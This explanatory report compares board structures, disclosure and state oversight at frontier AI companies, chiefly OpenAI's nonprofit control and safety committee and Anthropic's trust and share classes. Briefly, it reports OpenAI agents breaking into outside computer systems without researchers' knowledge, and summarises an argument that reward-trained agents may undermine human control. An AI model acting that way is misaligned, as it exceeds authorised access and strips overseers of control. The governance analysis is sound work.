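# Boards, public disclosure and government scrutiny at frontier AI companies: a comparison

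## What does a board of directors do, and when is oversight independent?

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable AI systems. In the United States they include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose parent company is Alphabet; Meta; Microsoft; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which his rocket company SpaceX now owns. China and France also have leading developers. As with other large companies, directors oversee the managers, the public reacts to what it learns about the companies, and governments can pass laws that bind them. Corporate governance is the set of rules that determine who controls a company and whom they answer to. These rules differ greatly among frontier AI companies.

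A public listing brings a company under a stock exchange's rules on boards and under securities law on disclosure. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have been public for years. SpaceX went public in June 2026, raising about $75 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

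OpenAI was still private in early December 2026. In June, the company said it had filed preliminary listing paperwork with the US securities regulator (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI IPO Timeline Slips?*, 2026). In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Fortune that it would not rush to list (Estrada, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, 2026). Most recently, EconoTimes reported on 1 December that OpenAI had delayed its listing to the first half of 2027 (*OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

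### From shareholders to directors to executives

In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints the executives who run the business. Much of American corporate law comes from Delaware, so its rules are the natural place to start, although companies incorporated elsewhere, including the Chinese and French developers, are governed by other statutes.

The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* puts a corporation's board in charge of its management unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation (its founding document) provides otherwise. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141* calls this perhaps the most important provision in corporate law, because it gives power over management to the board rather than the shareholders. A shareholder who thinks a new AI model is dangerous cannot order the company to withhold it. Shareholders can replace the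 directors, however, and holders of a majority of the votes may normally remove any director, with or without a reason.

Two exceptions to shareholders' power to remove directors without cause matter for AI companies. If directors serve staggered terms, shareholders can usually remove them only for cause. The certificate of incorporation may also give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, in which case only that class can remove them without cause. Anthropic uses the second arrangement, and a trust elects four of the company's seven directors through a single share.

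Private companies often choose their directors by negotiation. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture capital firms typically ask for board seats in return for money, so the people overseeing a startup's managers are often its investors. At OpenAI, by contrast, a nonprofit appoints the directors of the business.

A board of directors sets long-term strategy and hires and dismisses the chief executive. It can also adopt policies that bind management, such as a rule that no model goes on sale until certain tests are complete. The power to dismiss can be hard to use effectively. OpenAI's directors removed Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, but he returned to the job within days.

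A board can also delegate work to committees of its members. Under the Delaware Code, a committee may exercise nearly all of the board's authority, though it cannot change the bylaws or approve matters that the law reserves for a shareholder vote. Its actual authority depends on the resolution or bylaw that creates it, so a "safety committee" may have the power to block a product or may only advise the board. Fan and Nguyen want corporate law to require a board-level AI safety committee at AI startups. Delaware law currently permits such a committee but does not require one, and a requirement would do little unless it also specified what the committee could stop.

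Directors can also demand information from management, but most of them work part-time, and executives prepare much of what they read. The Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* adds that courts expect directors to examine such reports critically. This obligation is hard to meet if nobody on the board can tell whether a set of model evaluations was any good.

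### Who counts as an independent director

Managers may fill a board with colleagues and business partners, so stock exchanges set rules on directors' independence. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) requires most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. A director qualifies only if the board determines that the director has no material relationship with the company, either directly or as a partner, shareholder or officer of an organisation that has one. When judging the independence of members of the committee that sets executives' pay, the board must also consider any consulting fees they receive and any affiliation with the company or its subsidiaries. A newly listed company has a year to reach an independent majority.

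It is the board itself that makes this determination. The test is also narrower than the word "independent" suggests.

A director's independence does not depend on technical knowledge. A retired banker who doesn't know how a language model works can qualify as independent, while a safety researcher employed by the company cannot, even though the researcher may understand the risks better than anyone on the board.

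Personal loyalty is a harder case because the exchange's wording concerns ties to the company, and a long friendship with its chief executive is not obviously one. Delaware's courts go further and examine personal ties, but only when a lawsuit puts a director's impartiality in question. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a 2019 case about the ice cream maker Blue Bell, the state's Supreme Court accepted that long personal and professional ties to an executive can create a debt of gratitude that puts a director's independence in doubt, according to LexPlug's summary, *Marchand II v. Barnhill*.

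The test also doesn't cover commitment to a public mission. A director can have no ties to the company and still believe that the job is to raise the share price. A majority of independent directors is therefore weak evidence that a board will put safety ahead of revenue. The omission isn't really a defect in the exchange's rule, whose stated purpose is to improve board oversight and reduce damaging conflicts of interest.

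### Controlled companies and dual-class shares

Some listed companies need not meet even this standard. The NYSE defines a controlled company as one in which a single person, group or company holds more than 50% of the voting power for the election of directors. Such a company need not have a majority of independent directors or fully independent nominating and pay committees. It must still have an independent audit committee and disclose that it is using the exemption. Nasdaq also has a controlled-company category, and The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic falls into it.

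A founder can control a company in this sense while owning little of it, usually through dual-class shares, where one class carries more votes per share than the other. Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder owns 10, each with ten votes, and everyone else owns the remaining 90, each with one vote. The founder then has 100 of the 190 votes, a majority, with 10% of the shares.

| Holder | Shares | Votes per share | Votes | Share of all votes |
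|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 10 | 10 | 100 | 52.6% |
| Everyone else | 90 | 1 | 90 | 47.4% |
| Total | 100 | | 190 | 100% |

The founder wins every ordinary election even if all the other shareholders vote the other way. More generally, a founder whose shares carry *m* votes each needs just over 1/(*m* + 1) of the shares to hold a majority, which is about 9.1% at ten votes per share. In this example, the founder would lose the majority if the company issued ten more one-vote shares to outsiders, because the founder would then hold exactly half of the votes, 100 of 200.

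Under dual-class control, a director can also pass every test of independence and still depend on the founder to stay on the board. Shareholders with a majority of the votes can normally remove a director without giving a reason, so a founder with 52.6% of the votes can remove one who becomes inconvenient.

### What the law requires of directors

Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act in someone else's interest. In Delaware, they owe these duties to the corporation and its shareholders. The duty of loyalty requires a director to act in good faith for the corporation and not for personal gain. The duty of care requires a director to inform themselves adequately before making decisions.

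Courts enforce directors' duties of care and loyalty with restraint. Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess a decision that turned out badly if most of the directors had no conflict of interest and the board acted carefully and in good faith. Directors usually breach the duty of care only if they are grossly negligent, and a company's charter may excuse them from paying damages for such breaches, but not for disloyalty.

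So a great deal depends on whether a failure of oversight counts as carelessness or disloyalty. A line of cases that began with *Caremark* in 1996 treats the worst failures as disloyalty. According to the law firm Skadden (2019), directors can become liable in two ways. They can utterly fail to set up any system of reporting or controls, or they can set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it.

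The Blue Bell case is an example of the first kind of failure. The company made only ice cream, and it had a listeria outbreak. Shareholders sued the directors, but a lower court dismissed the claim, partly because managers had reported regularly to the board on the company's operations. According to an account on the legal site JD Supra, none of those reports specifically addressed food safety, and the board had no committee for it. The Supreme Court revived the claim. It said that food safety was "mission critical" for such a company, and that the board had to make a good faith effort to have its own system for monitoring it.

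It is tempting to read this across to AI. A company whose main product is a frontier model would struggle to argue that the model's safety is a side issue, and a board that never received a report on it would look rather like Blue Bell's. But there are reasons not to expect much from the doctrine:

- The ruling let a lawsuit proceed. It did not find the directors liable, and Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) saw no sea change in it.
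- Plaintiffs must prove bad faith. A monitoring system that worked poorly is not enough, as the law firm Goodwin (2019) points out; the directors must have known that they were not doing their jobs, or have ignored clear warnings.
- The duty is at its clearest where there is a law to comply with. The State of Delaware describes it as an effort to ensure that the company has policies for obeying the regulations that apply to it. Food makers have detailed safety rules to follow. Where AI developers have few, a court has less to measure a board against.

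A board that sets up a safety committee, receives regular reports and then approves a risky release has probably met its duty of oversight, whether or not the release was wise.

### The public benefit corporation

Anthropic and OpenAI's business are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), a legal form that seems to demand more of directors. A PBC is a for-profit company whose certificate of incorporation names one or more public benefits it exists to promote. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated public benefit.

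This legally protects directors who forgo profit for the sake of safety, but it is much more doubtful that it obliges them to do so. A director satisfies the duty if the decision is informed, free of conflicts, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve", so almost any defensible compromise is enough. Owning shares in the company does not by itself count as a conflict, so a director with a fortune in its stock may still weigh profit against the public benefit. Unless the company's charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who fails to strike the balance has not acted in bad faith or disloyally, so the charter can excuse the director from paying damages.

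People affected by the company cannot enforce the balance. Under the statute, directors owe them no duty on account of the public benefit, and only shareholders may sue. In a private PBC, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed PBC, they must together own at least 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

The Tech Portal values Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion, based on its offer price and shares outstanding, so the 2% threshold for suing would be about $22 billion. Since the listing, shareholders have needed only $2 million worth of shares, or roughly 24,100 shares at the $83 offer price. OpenAI is still subject to the 2% rule. At the $1.25 trillion valuation that EconoTimes says it is seeking, the threshold would be about $25 billion, more than the $20 billion it hopes to raise in the whole round. A public listing therefore lets many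 more shareholders sue over a company's mission, even if their claim would be weak.

PBCs must also report to their shareholders at least every two years on their objectives, the standards they use to measure progress, and how well they have met those objectives. They need not publish this report or have an outside body certify it unless their certificate of incorporation or bylaws require it.

### Three questions for any overseer

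Directors are one kind of overseer among several, and legal labels such as "independent" or "public benefit" describe only part of what makes any of them effective. It helps to put the same three questions to each:

1. Who appoints it, and who can remove it?
2. What can it stop?
3. What can it see?

A board's greatest strength is its power to act. It can cancel a release or dismiss the chief executive overnight. It can also learn a good deal about the company if it knows what to ask for and managers answer candidly. Boards differ most in who controls them, which may be dispersed shareholders, a founder, a trust or a nonprofit. A board that the chief executive can replace formally has all of these powers but has little freedom to use them against the chief executive.

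Public scrutiny is more independent of the company than board oversight is. A company does not appoint the journalists, academics and customers who examine it and cannot dismiss them, although it can cut off an outside researcher's access. Unlike a board, they cannot stop a decision directly, but they can influence the company through lost sales, damage to its reputation, and pressure on directors and officials. They see what the company chooses to publish, what the law requires it to publish, and what employees leak.

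Voters elect legislators, though companies can spend money to influence both. A legislature can stop more than any board can, because a statute binds every developer in its jurisdiction, including those whose directors would never have acted. But legislatures are slow, and a law passed after a model's release may come too late for that model. They also start with little inside knowledge. Unlike the public, a legislature such as the US Congress can compel companies to hand over documents and executives to testify, but its members have to know enough to ask.

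## How does OpenAI's nonprofit control its business, and what can its safety committee stop?

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints every director of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs ChatGPT and is worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A committee of the Foundation's board can also stop the Group from releasing a model. These are strong powers, but most of the people who exercise them also sit on the Group's board.

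### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI means AI that could outdo people at most economically valuable work. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary, which capped how much investors could earn.

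OpenAI later proposed to end the nonprofit's control. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024 (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025), and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, ran a separate investigation. On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced a new plan under which the nonprofit would keep control and become a large shareholder (OpenAI, 2025). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, acknowledged changing the plan in discussion with the two states.

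OpenAI announced the final structure on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit became OpenAI Group PBC. Investors exchanged their interests, which had capped returns, for ordinary shares without a cap. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would not oppose the plan in court, having secured concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets.

OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the stakes at closing as 26% for the Foundation, roughly 27% for Microsoft, and 47% for current and former employees and other investors. The company valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion, which implies that the whole business was worth about $500 billion.

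Those percentages are probably out of date. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion including the new money, according to the investor site SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*. If OpenAI issued new shares for all of that money, the new investors received about 14% of the company. If neither the Foundation nor Microsoft bought any of those shares, the Foundation's stake would have fallen from 26% to about 22%, and Microsoft's from 27% to about 23%. In June 2026, OpenAI's own page still gave only the figures at closing.

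### How the Foundation appoints and removes directors

The Foundation controls the Group through a special class of shares, called Class N common stock. As long as it keeps these shares, it alone can appoint the Group's directors. Selling ordinary shares to new investors reduces the Foundation's stake but doesn't affect this right.

The Class N shares also give the Foundation a veto over some of the Group's decisions. Under the memorandum of understanding that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the Group needs the Foundation's written approval to:

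- change the mission in its charter, or amend its corporate governance guidelines;
- sell the company or its material assets;
- issue more Class N shares, or create other shares that can vote on directors, with an exception for some Class B shares;
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder.

The Foundation's power to remove the Group's directors is less secure than its power to appoint them. OpenAI states that the Foundation can replace the directors at any time. But Not For Private Gain, a campaign that began with a 2025 open letter from former OpenAI employees, academics and others, describes the Foundation's right to fire them as "non-exclusive". The wording that both states obtained is consistent with this, since it uses the word "sole" for the power to appoint directors but not for the power to remove them. Neither state named anyone else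 who could remove a director, and anyone who did so would still have to accept the Foundation's choice of replacement.

The Foundation could also give up its control voluntarily. Under the memorandum, the Foundation's board decides whether to relinquish the Class N shares, so who sits on that board matters a great deal.

### Who sits on the two boards

OpenAI listed eight Foundation directors in mid-2026. In July, the OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez and Robin Vince would join both boards. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connected their appointments with a possible stock market listing in 2027. Paul Christiano joined only the Foundation's board on 9 September, which appears to be the latest change as of early December 2026.

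| Director | Background | Foundation board | Group board | Safety committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair of both boards) | Former Facebook and Twitter executive | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Oncologist, former head of the Gates Foundation | Yes | Yes | No |
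| Paul Nakasone | Retired US Army general | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Infrastructure investor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| David Vélez | Chief executive of Nubank | Yes | Yes | No |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of BNY | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zico Kolter | Machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon | Yes | Observer | Chair |
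| Paul Christiano | AI alignment researcher | Yes | Observer | Yes |

On this count, the Foundation has eleven directors, nine of whom make up the Group's board. D'Angelo, whom Inside Philanthropy calls the board's longest-serving director, was on the board that dismissed Altman in November 2023.

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the Group's board, which weakens the Foundation as a check on the Group. If the Group's directors approved something that conflicted with the mission, the Foundation could replace them, but those nine would be judging their own decision. Kolter and Christiano, who sit only on the Foundation's board, would need four of the nine to join them to make a majority of six. The Foundation's stake of about a quarter of the shares is well above the 2% needed to bring a lawsuit, but a decision to sue would also need votes from at least four of the nine.

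The two jobs also carry different duties. The nine serve only the mission as Foundation directors, but as Group directors they must ordinarily balance it against other interests, including shareholders' returns. OpenAI's deal with the states removes this conflict for safety and security, where the Group's directors may consider only the mission. The conflict remains for other decisions, such as how the company raises money or whom it sells to. Even on safety, the rule works only if the directors recognise that a decision is about safety, and a director who believes that wider access to AI benefits humanity can favour a quick release on the grounds that it serves the mission.

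OpenAI justifies the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". This is a fair point, because a separate nonprofit board would know less about the business and might depend on the Group's directors for most of its information. Under the California memorandum, people on both boards must also take annual training on their duties to each. The Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training.

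California also requires a majority of the Group's directors to be independent, and OpenAI describes all the directors on its mid-2026 list except Altman as independent. But the Group's board decides who meets this test, much as a listed company's board does under stock exchange rules. The test concerns ties to management and outside interests, so a director can pass it and still be responsible for overseeing a board they sit on.

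### What the Safety and Security Committee can stop

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) started out much weaker than it is now. When OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024, its job was to make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was a member. Kolter joined that August, and OpenAI described his research as focused on AI safety, alignment and the robustness of machine learning systems. In September 2024 OpenAI removed Altman from the committee and made Kolter its chair, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee also gained authority to supervise safety evaluations and delay launches. If those four members are all still on the committee, Christiano is the fifth. Three of them are also directors of the Group.

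The safety committee's central power is to require mitigations (changes or safeguards that reduce a model's risk), "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do so even when the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. A company's safety framework can only cover dangers that its writers thought of, so this power lets the committee hold back a model that passes every test but behaves in a way the committee finds worrying.

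The California memorandum reinforces this power by requiring the Foundation and the Group to agree in writing that the SSC has "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security, and to give the attorney general a copy. TechCrunch reported in September 2026 that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model, according to the Ukrainian version, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026).

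It's less clear what the committee can do before a release. Its remit covers the company's safety practices in developing and deploying models, and the approval right could be broad enough to let it stop a training run or the use of a new model inside the company. But the only stopping power that either state's terms specify is over releases. A committee that acted only when a model was ready for customers would be too late to prevent harm during training and testing. Christiano's appointment followed incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into outside computer systems without its researchers' knowledge, according to Raj in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*.

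The committee's authority comes from a written decision of the Foundation's board, dated 15 September 2024. That board could presumably narrow the committee's authority, although OpenAI must give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change. The committee cannot dismiss an executive who resists it. It would have to persuade the Group's board to do so, or persuade the Foundation's board to replace the Group's directors.

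Kolter has better access to information than most outside overseers. He may attend every meeting of the Group's board and its committees, and he receives everything regularly shared with the directors, plus any additional information they get on safety and security. But this mostly lets him see what the directors see, so if managers never tell the board about a worrying test result, he won't learn of it from the board's papers.

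The Group must also give the Foundation reasonable access to its research, models and employees without charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what the Foundation reasonably needs. The SSC could use this provision to have engineers examine a model for it, if the full board supports the request. An outside director with a few days a month for the job would probably learn more this way than by reading summaries.

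The public learns little about how the committee uses its powers. The California memorandum requires the Group to publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission, which is more than Delaware law requires of a public benefit corporation. Neither state required the committee to publish its decisions, its reasons or its members' votes. Some of the best evidence comes from the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*, in which Kolter testified that the committee had used its authority to delay releases, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). After the security incidents of 2026, TechCrunch asked OpenAI for Kolter's view of the company's approach to safety and received no answer. He had not commented publicly on the incidents by then.

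### Paul Christiano's appointment

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training language models on people's judgements of their answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. His appointment gives the SSC a second member with deep technical knowledge of AI safety. He has one of the eleven votes on the Foundation's board, but attends the Group's board meetings as an observer, without a vote.

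On the day of his appointment, Christiano (2026) warned in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, but stressed that these numbers expressed his own beliefs and did not come from a precise model.

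He argues that AI systems may soon automate AI research. Each improvement would then produce better automated researchers, which could lead to superintelligent systems within months. Developers also train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can, which he says may teach the agents to undermine human control when doing so increases their reward. He thinks developers can reduce the danger on their own, including by slowing down where necessary, but that reaching an acceptable level of risk would require governments to coordinate.

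Christiano also wrote that his joining neither endorsed nor criticized OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, his presence on the board is only modest evidence that OpenAI is safe. It does show that the Foundation was willing to appoint someone who publicly doubts the industry, which has some value on a board where nine of the eleven members also help run the business.

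The appointment created a conflict of interest, because Christiano helps to oversee OpenAI while advising a US government agency that may test its models. He is still a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Department of Commerce body that evaluates frontier models, including for risks to national security. The OpenAI Foundation stated in a footnote to its announcement that in his government role he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The second recusal also keeps him from assessing OpenAI's competitors.

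These recusals address the most obvious danger, that he might go easy on OpenAI or hard on its rivals. But general work on safety standards affects every developer, including OpenAI, and it's unclear whether that counts as a matter "related to" OpenAI. He may also know things about competitors' models from his earlier evaluations. The footnote covers only his government work, so he could presumably still take part when the committee discusses how OpenAI should respond to CAISI. It also names no one to check that he complies. The recusals also mean that CAISI can no longer use one of the field's best-known researchers to evaluate models.

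### What the attorneys general obtained, and how they can enforce it

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had leverage because OpenAI's assets belonged to a charity. Each agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for commitments. Delaware published its terms in an announcement, and California set out its terms in a signed memorandum.

| Subject | Delaware | California |
|---|---|---|
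| Safety decisions | Group directors may consider only the mission | The same, written into the Group's charter |
| Safety committee | Stays with the Foundation and can halt releases | The same, plus a contractual approval right and notice of changes to its authority |
| Separation of the boards | Within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, stay off the Group's board | Within a year, the chair and at least one "current" Foundation director serve only on the Foundation's board |
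| Independence | No separate term announced | A majority of the Group's board, and all members of its audit, pay and nominating committees |
| Observer | Committee chair attends all Group board and committee meetings | The same |
| Notice | Advance notice of significant governance changes | 21 days before the Foundation consents to certain major changes |
| Disputes | No procedure announced | San Francisco Superior Court |

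Christiano's appointment seems to satisfy Delaware's term on the separation of the boards. California's term is harder to judge because of the word "current". Christiano joined almost eleven months after the agreement, so he was not a Foundation director when OpenAI signed it. In its own account, OpenAI also refers to a second director who would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board. If "current" means a director in October 2025, one of the original members should have left the Group's board by late October 2026, and eight people rather than nine would sit on both boards. The Foundation linked Christiano's appointment to its commitments to the states without saying that he fills this seat.

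California has the clearer route to enforcement. OpenAI agreed that the San Francisco court would resolve disputes under the memorandum, and neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent. The attorney general also supervises charitable assets under state law, and his promise not to object depended on OpenAI giving him accurate and complete information. He can meet members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee twice a year and senior managers of the Group every quarter.

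The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the Group's mission, a material reduction in its Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The 21 days don't begin until the notice is complete. The attorney general may hire experts to review the proposal, and the Foundation must pay their reasonable costs. He can't veto a change, so to stop one he would have to persuade OpenAI to abandon it or go to court. Three weeks is very little time compared with Delaware's review of the restructuring, which took more than a year.

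Delaware's position rests more on general law. The state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, and Jennings's office describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". This partly fills a gap in the law on public benefit corporations, which does not let the people a company affects sue over its public benefit. At OpenAI, the attorney general, an elected official, can act for them against the nonprofit parent. But the public still depends on her willingness to act, and her announcement gave no procedure or penalty for a breach.

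Both states would find some terms easier to enforce than others. A court can easily determine whether Kolter was admitted to a meeting or whether OpenAI gave notice on time, but it would struggle to determine whether directors secretly thought about profit when they approved a model.

### The critics' case and OpenAI's reply

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). On this view, the Foundation's legal powers matter little if its directors share the company's commercial outlook.

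Not For Private Gain took a more mixed view of the final deal. It recognised that the Foundation had kept real powers over safety and appointments, and argued that how OpenAI used them might matter more than the legal terms. By September 2026 the campaign saw "some limited evidence" that the nonprofit was trying to do its job, chiefly Kolter's testimony about delayed releases. That testimony is a partial answer to Weissman, since the committee has evidently told the business to wait, although delaying a release is a milder step than refusing one.

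Other critics argue that the nonprofit received too little. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, argued that a fair deal would have left it with more than half of the shares, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Under the old profit caps, the nonprofit stood to receive the profits above the limit, which could have been enormous if OpenAI built AGI. OpenAI replies that the Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares later. The Foundation receives these shares if the Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. That would value the company at over $5 trillion even without new shares, so the warrant helps only in the most successful outcomes, and even then it replaces only part of what the nonprofit gave up.

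OpenAI defends the whole arrangement as the "strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today" and argues that ordinary shares align the Foundation's resources with the company's success. This alignment works against safety, because when the directors decide whether to hold back a profitable model, their decision also affects how much their own charity is worth. At the closing valuation, each 1% fall in the share price would cost the Foundation about $1.3 billion that it could otherwise spend on its charitable work.

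### What a stock market listing would change

*OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that the draft prospectus OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 is confidential. The company has not published any offering terms that would change the Foundation's control.

Listing OpenAI's shares would not by itself end the Foundation's control. Public shareholders could not elect directors unless the Foundation allowed it, and a material cut to the Foundation's Class N rights would require notice to California. OpenAI would probably qualify as a controlled company, because the Foundation alone chooses the Group's directors. Stock exchanges exempt controlled companies from needing a majority of independent directors, but OpenAI's agreement with California would still require one.

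The listing would put more pressure on the people who hold the Foundation's powers. Nine of them would also be directors of a public company whose share price would react within minutes if the safety committee delayed a model. The prospectus should at least answer some open questions about the structure, including who besides the Foundation can remove a director and how much of the company the Foundation still owns.

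## Who controls Anthropic: its trust, its founders or its shareholders?

A trust and seven co-founders share control of Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. The co-founders have 50.1% of the votes on other shareholder business, including the election of the remaining three directors. Investors who bought shares in the November 2026 offering can't outvote the founders or remove the directors the trust elects.

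The prospectus is the main public source on this arrangement. Anthropic sent US regulators a confidential draft on 1 June 2026. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) dates the first public version to 26 October. Anthropic amended it on 2 November and issued a final version for the share sale.

### How the trust works

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in 2023. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three of its outside lawyers on the project, explained the design that year in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They describe the LTBT as a "purpose trust", which exists to pursue a goal, whereas most trusts hold property for particular people, such as someone's children. The LTBT's trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic combines profit with its mission of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

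A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue the trustees for neglecting their duties. The lawyers name two other enforcers, the company itself and groups of shareholders who have held enough of its stock for long enough. These are the parties whose commercial interests the trust is supposed to balance. At OpenAI, by contrast, the attorneys general of Delaware and California can act for the public against the nonprofit parent.

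The trust's power comes from a special class of shares, Class T. In 2023 these shares let the trustees elect one of Anthropic's five directors, rising to two and then three as time passed or as the company raised more money. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the board has since grown to seven directors, and the trust has had the right to elect four of them since February 2026. This newsletter article lists a bot as co-author but cites the final prospectus throughout.

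The trustees may request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse in some cases, for example to protect confidential customer information or avoid a clearly disproportionate expense. It must also give the trust advance notice of certain major decisions. These include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a forum post on the charter as it stood before the offering. The notice gives the trustees time to object, but they could stop the transfer only through the directors they elect.

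The trustees also have no authority over Anthropic's strategy or day-to-day management. They don't approve models or decide which requests Claude refuses. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, either. They could, however, replace any of their four directors who refused to dismiss him, and four votes would be enough on a full board. Acting through directors makes the trust slower than OpenAI's safety committee, which can halt a release itself, but the trust can change who sits on the company's board and the committee can't.

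### Who the trustees are and how they get their seats

Anthropic chose the first trustees. Since then, the trustees have chosen their own successors by majority vote. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit.

The lawyers present the short terms as a form of accountability, because trustees must regularly win the approval of their peers. But nobody outside the trust has a vote, so a trustee could serve for decades by staying on good terms with the others, or lose the seat within a year by falling out with them.

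Anthropic has some influence over whom the trustees appoint. The 2023 design required them to consult the company's directors and chief executive first. Zinner describes a similar rule in the final prospectus, under which the trustees must notify the board's nominating committee in advance. Neither rule lets the company block an appointment.

The trust has five positions, and one was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader, chaired the trust in late October 2026, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carried a Reuters report. Christopher Stubbs joined on 21 October. Anthropic has also announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Reports differ on the other members, and it's unclear whom Stubbs replaced.

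The prospectus calls for trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Shah's and Bernanke's careers fit that description. The trustees' main job is to pick directors who can judge technical risks, which is difficult for people who can't judge those risks themselves.

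### The five classes of shares

Anthropic's charter separates the right to profit from the right to vote. Its common stock has five classes, and the public can buy only one of them.

| Class | Who holds it | Share of profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | Yes | One per share; together 49.9% of the general vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Only on limited matters |
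| F | Founder LLC (one share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires it |
| T | The trust (one share) | No | Elects and removes four directors |

The "general vote" covers matters that go to shareholders as a whole, including the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose. The trust's share normally doesn't count in this vote.

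Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, writes that the structure also borrows from the New York Times. Anthropic claims that its model has no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Both can be true, because founder control and special rights to elect directors are old ideas, but Anthropic gives them to two different bodies.

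Class N stock keeps Anthropic's largest commercial partners out of its elections. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company's stock and Google 13.4%, but neither has a general vote. If they sell these shares to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally convert to Class A and gain a vote. The new votes come out of the 49.9% that Class A holders share, so they don't reduce the founders' voting power.

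### What a public shareholder's vote is worth

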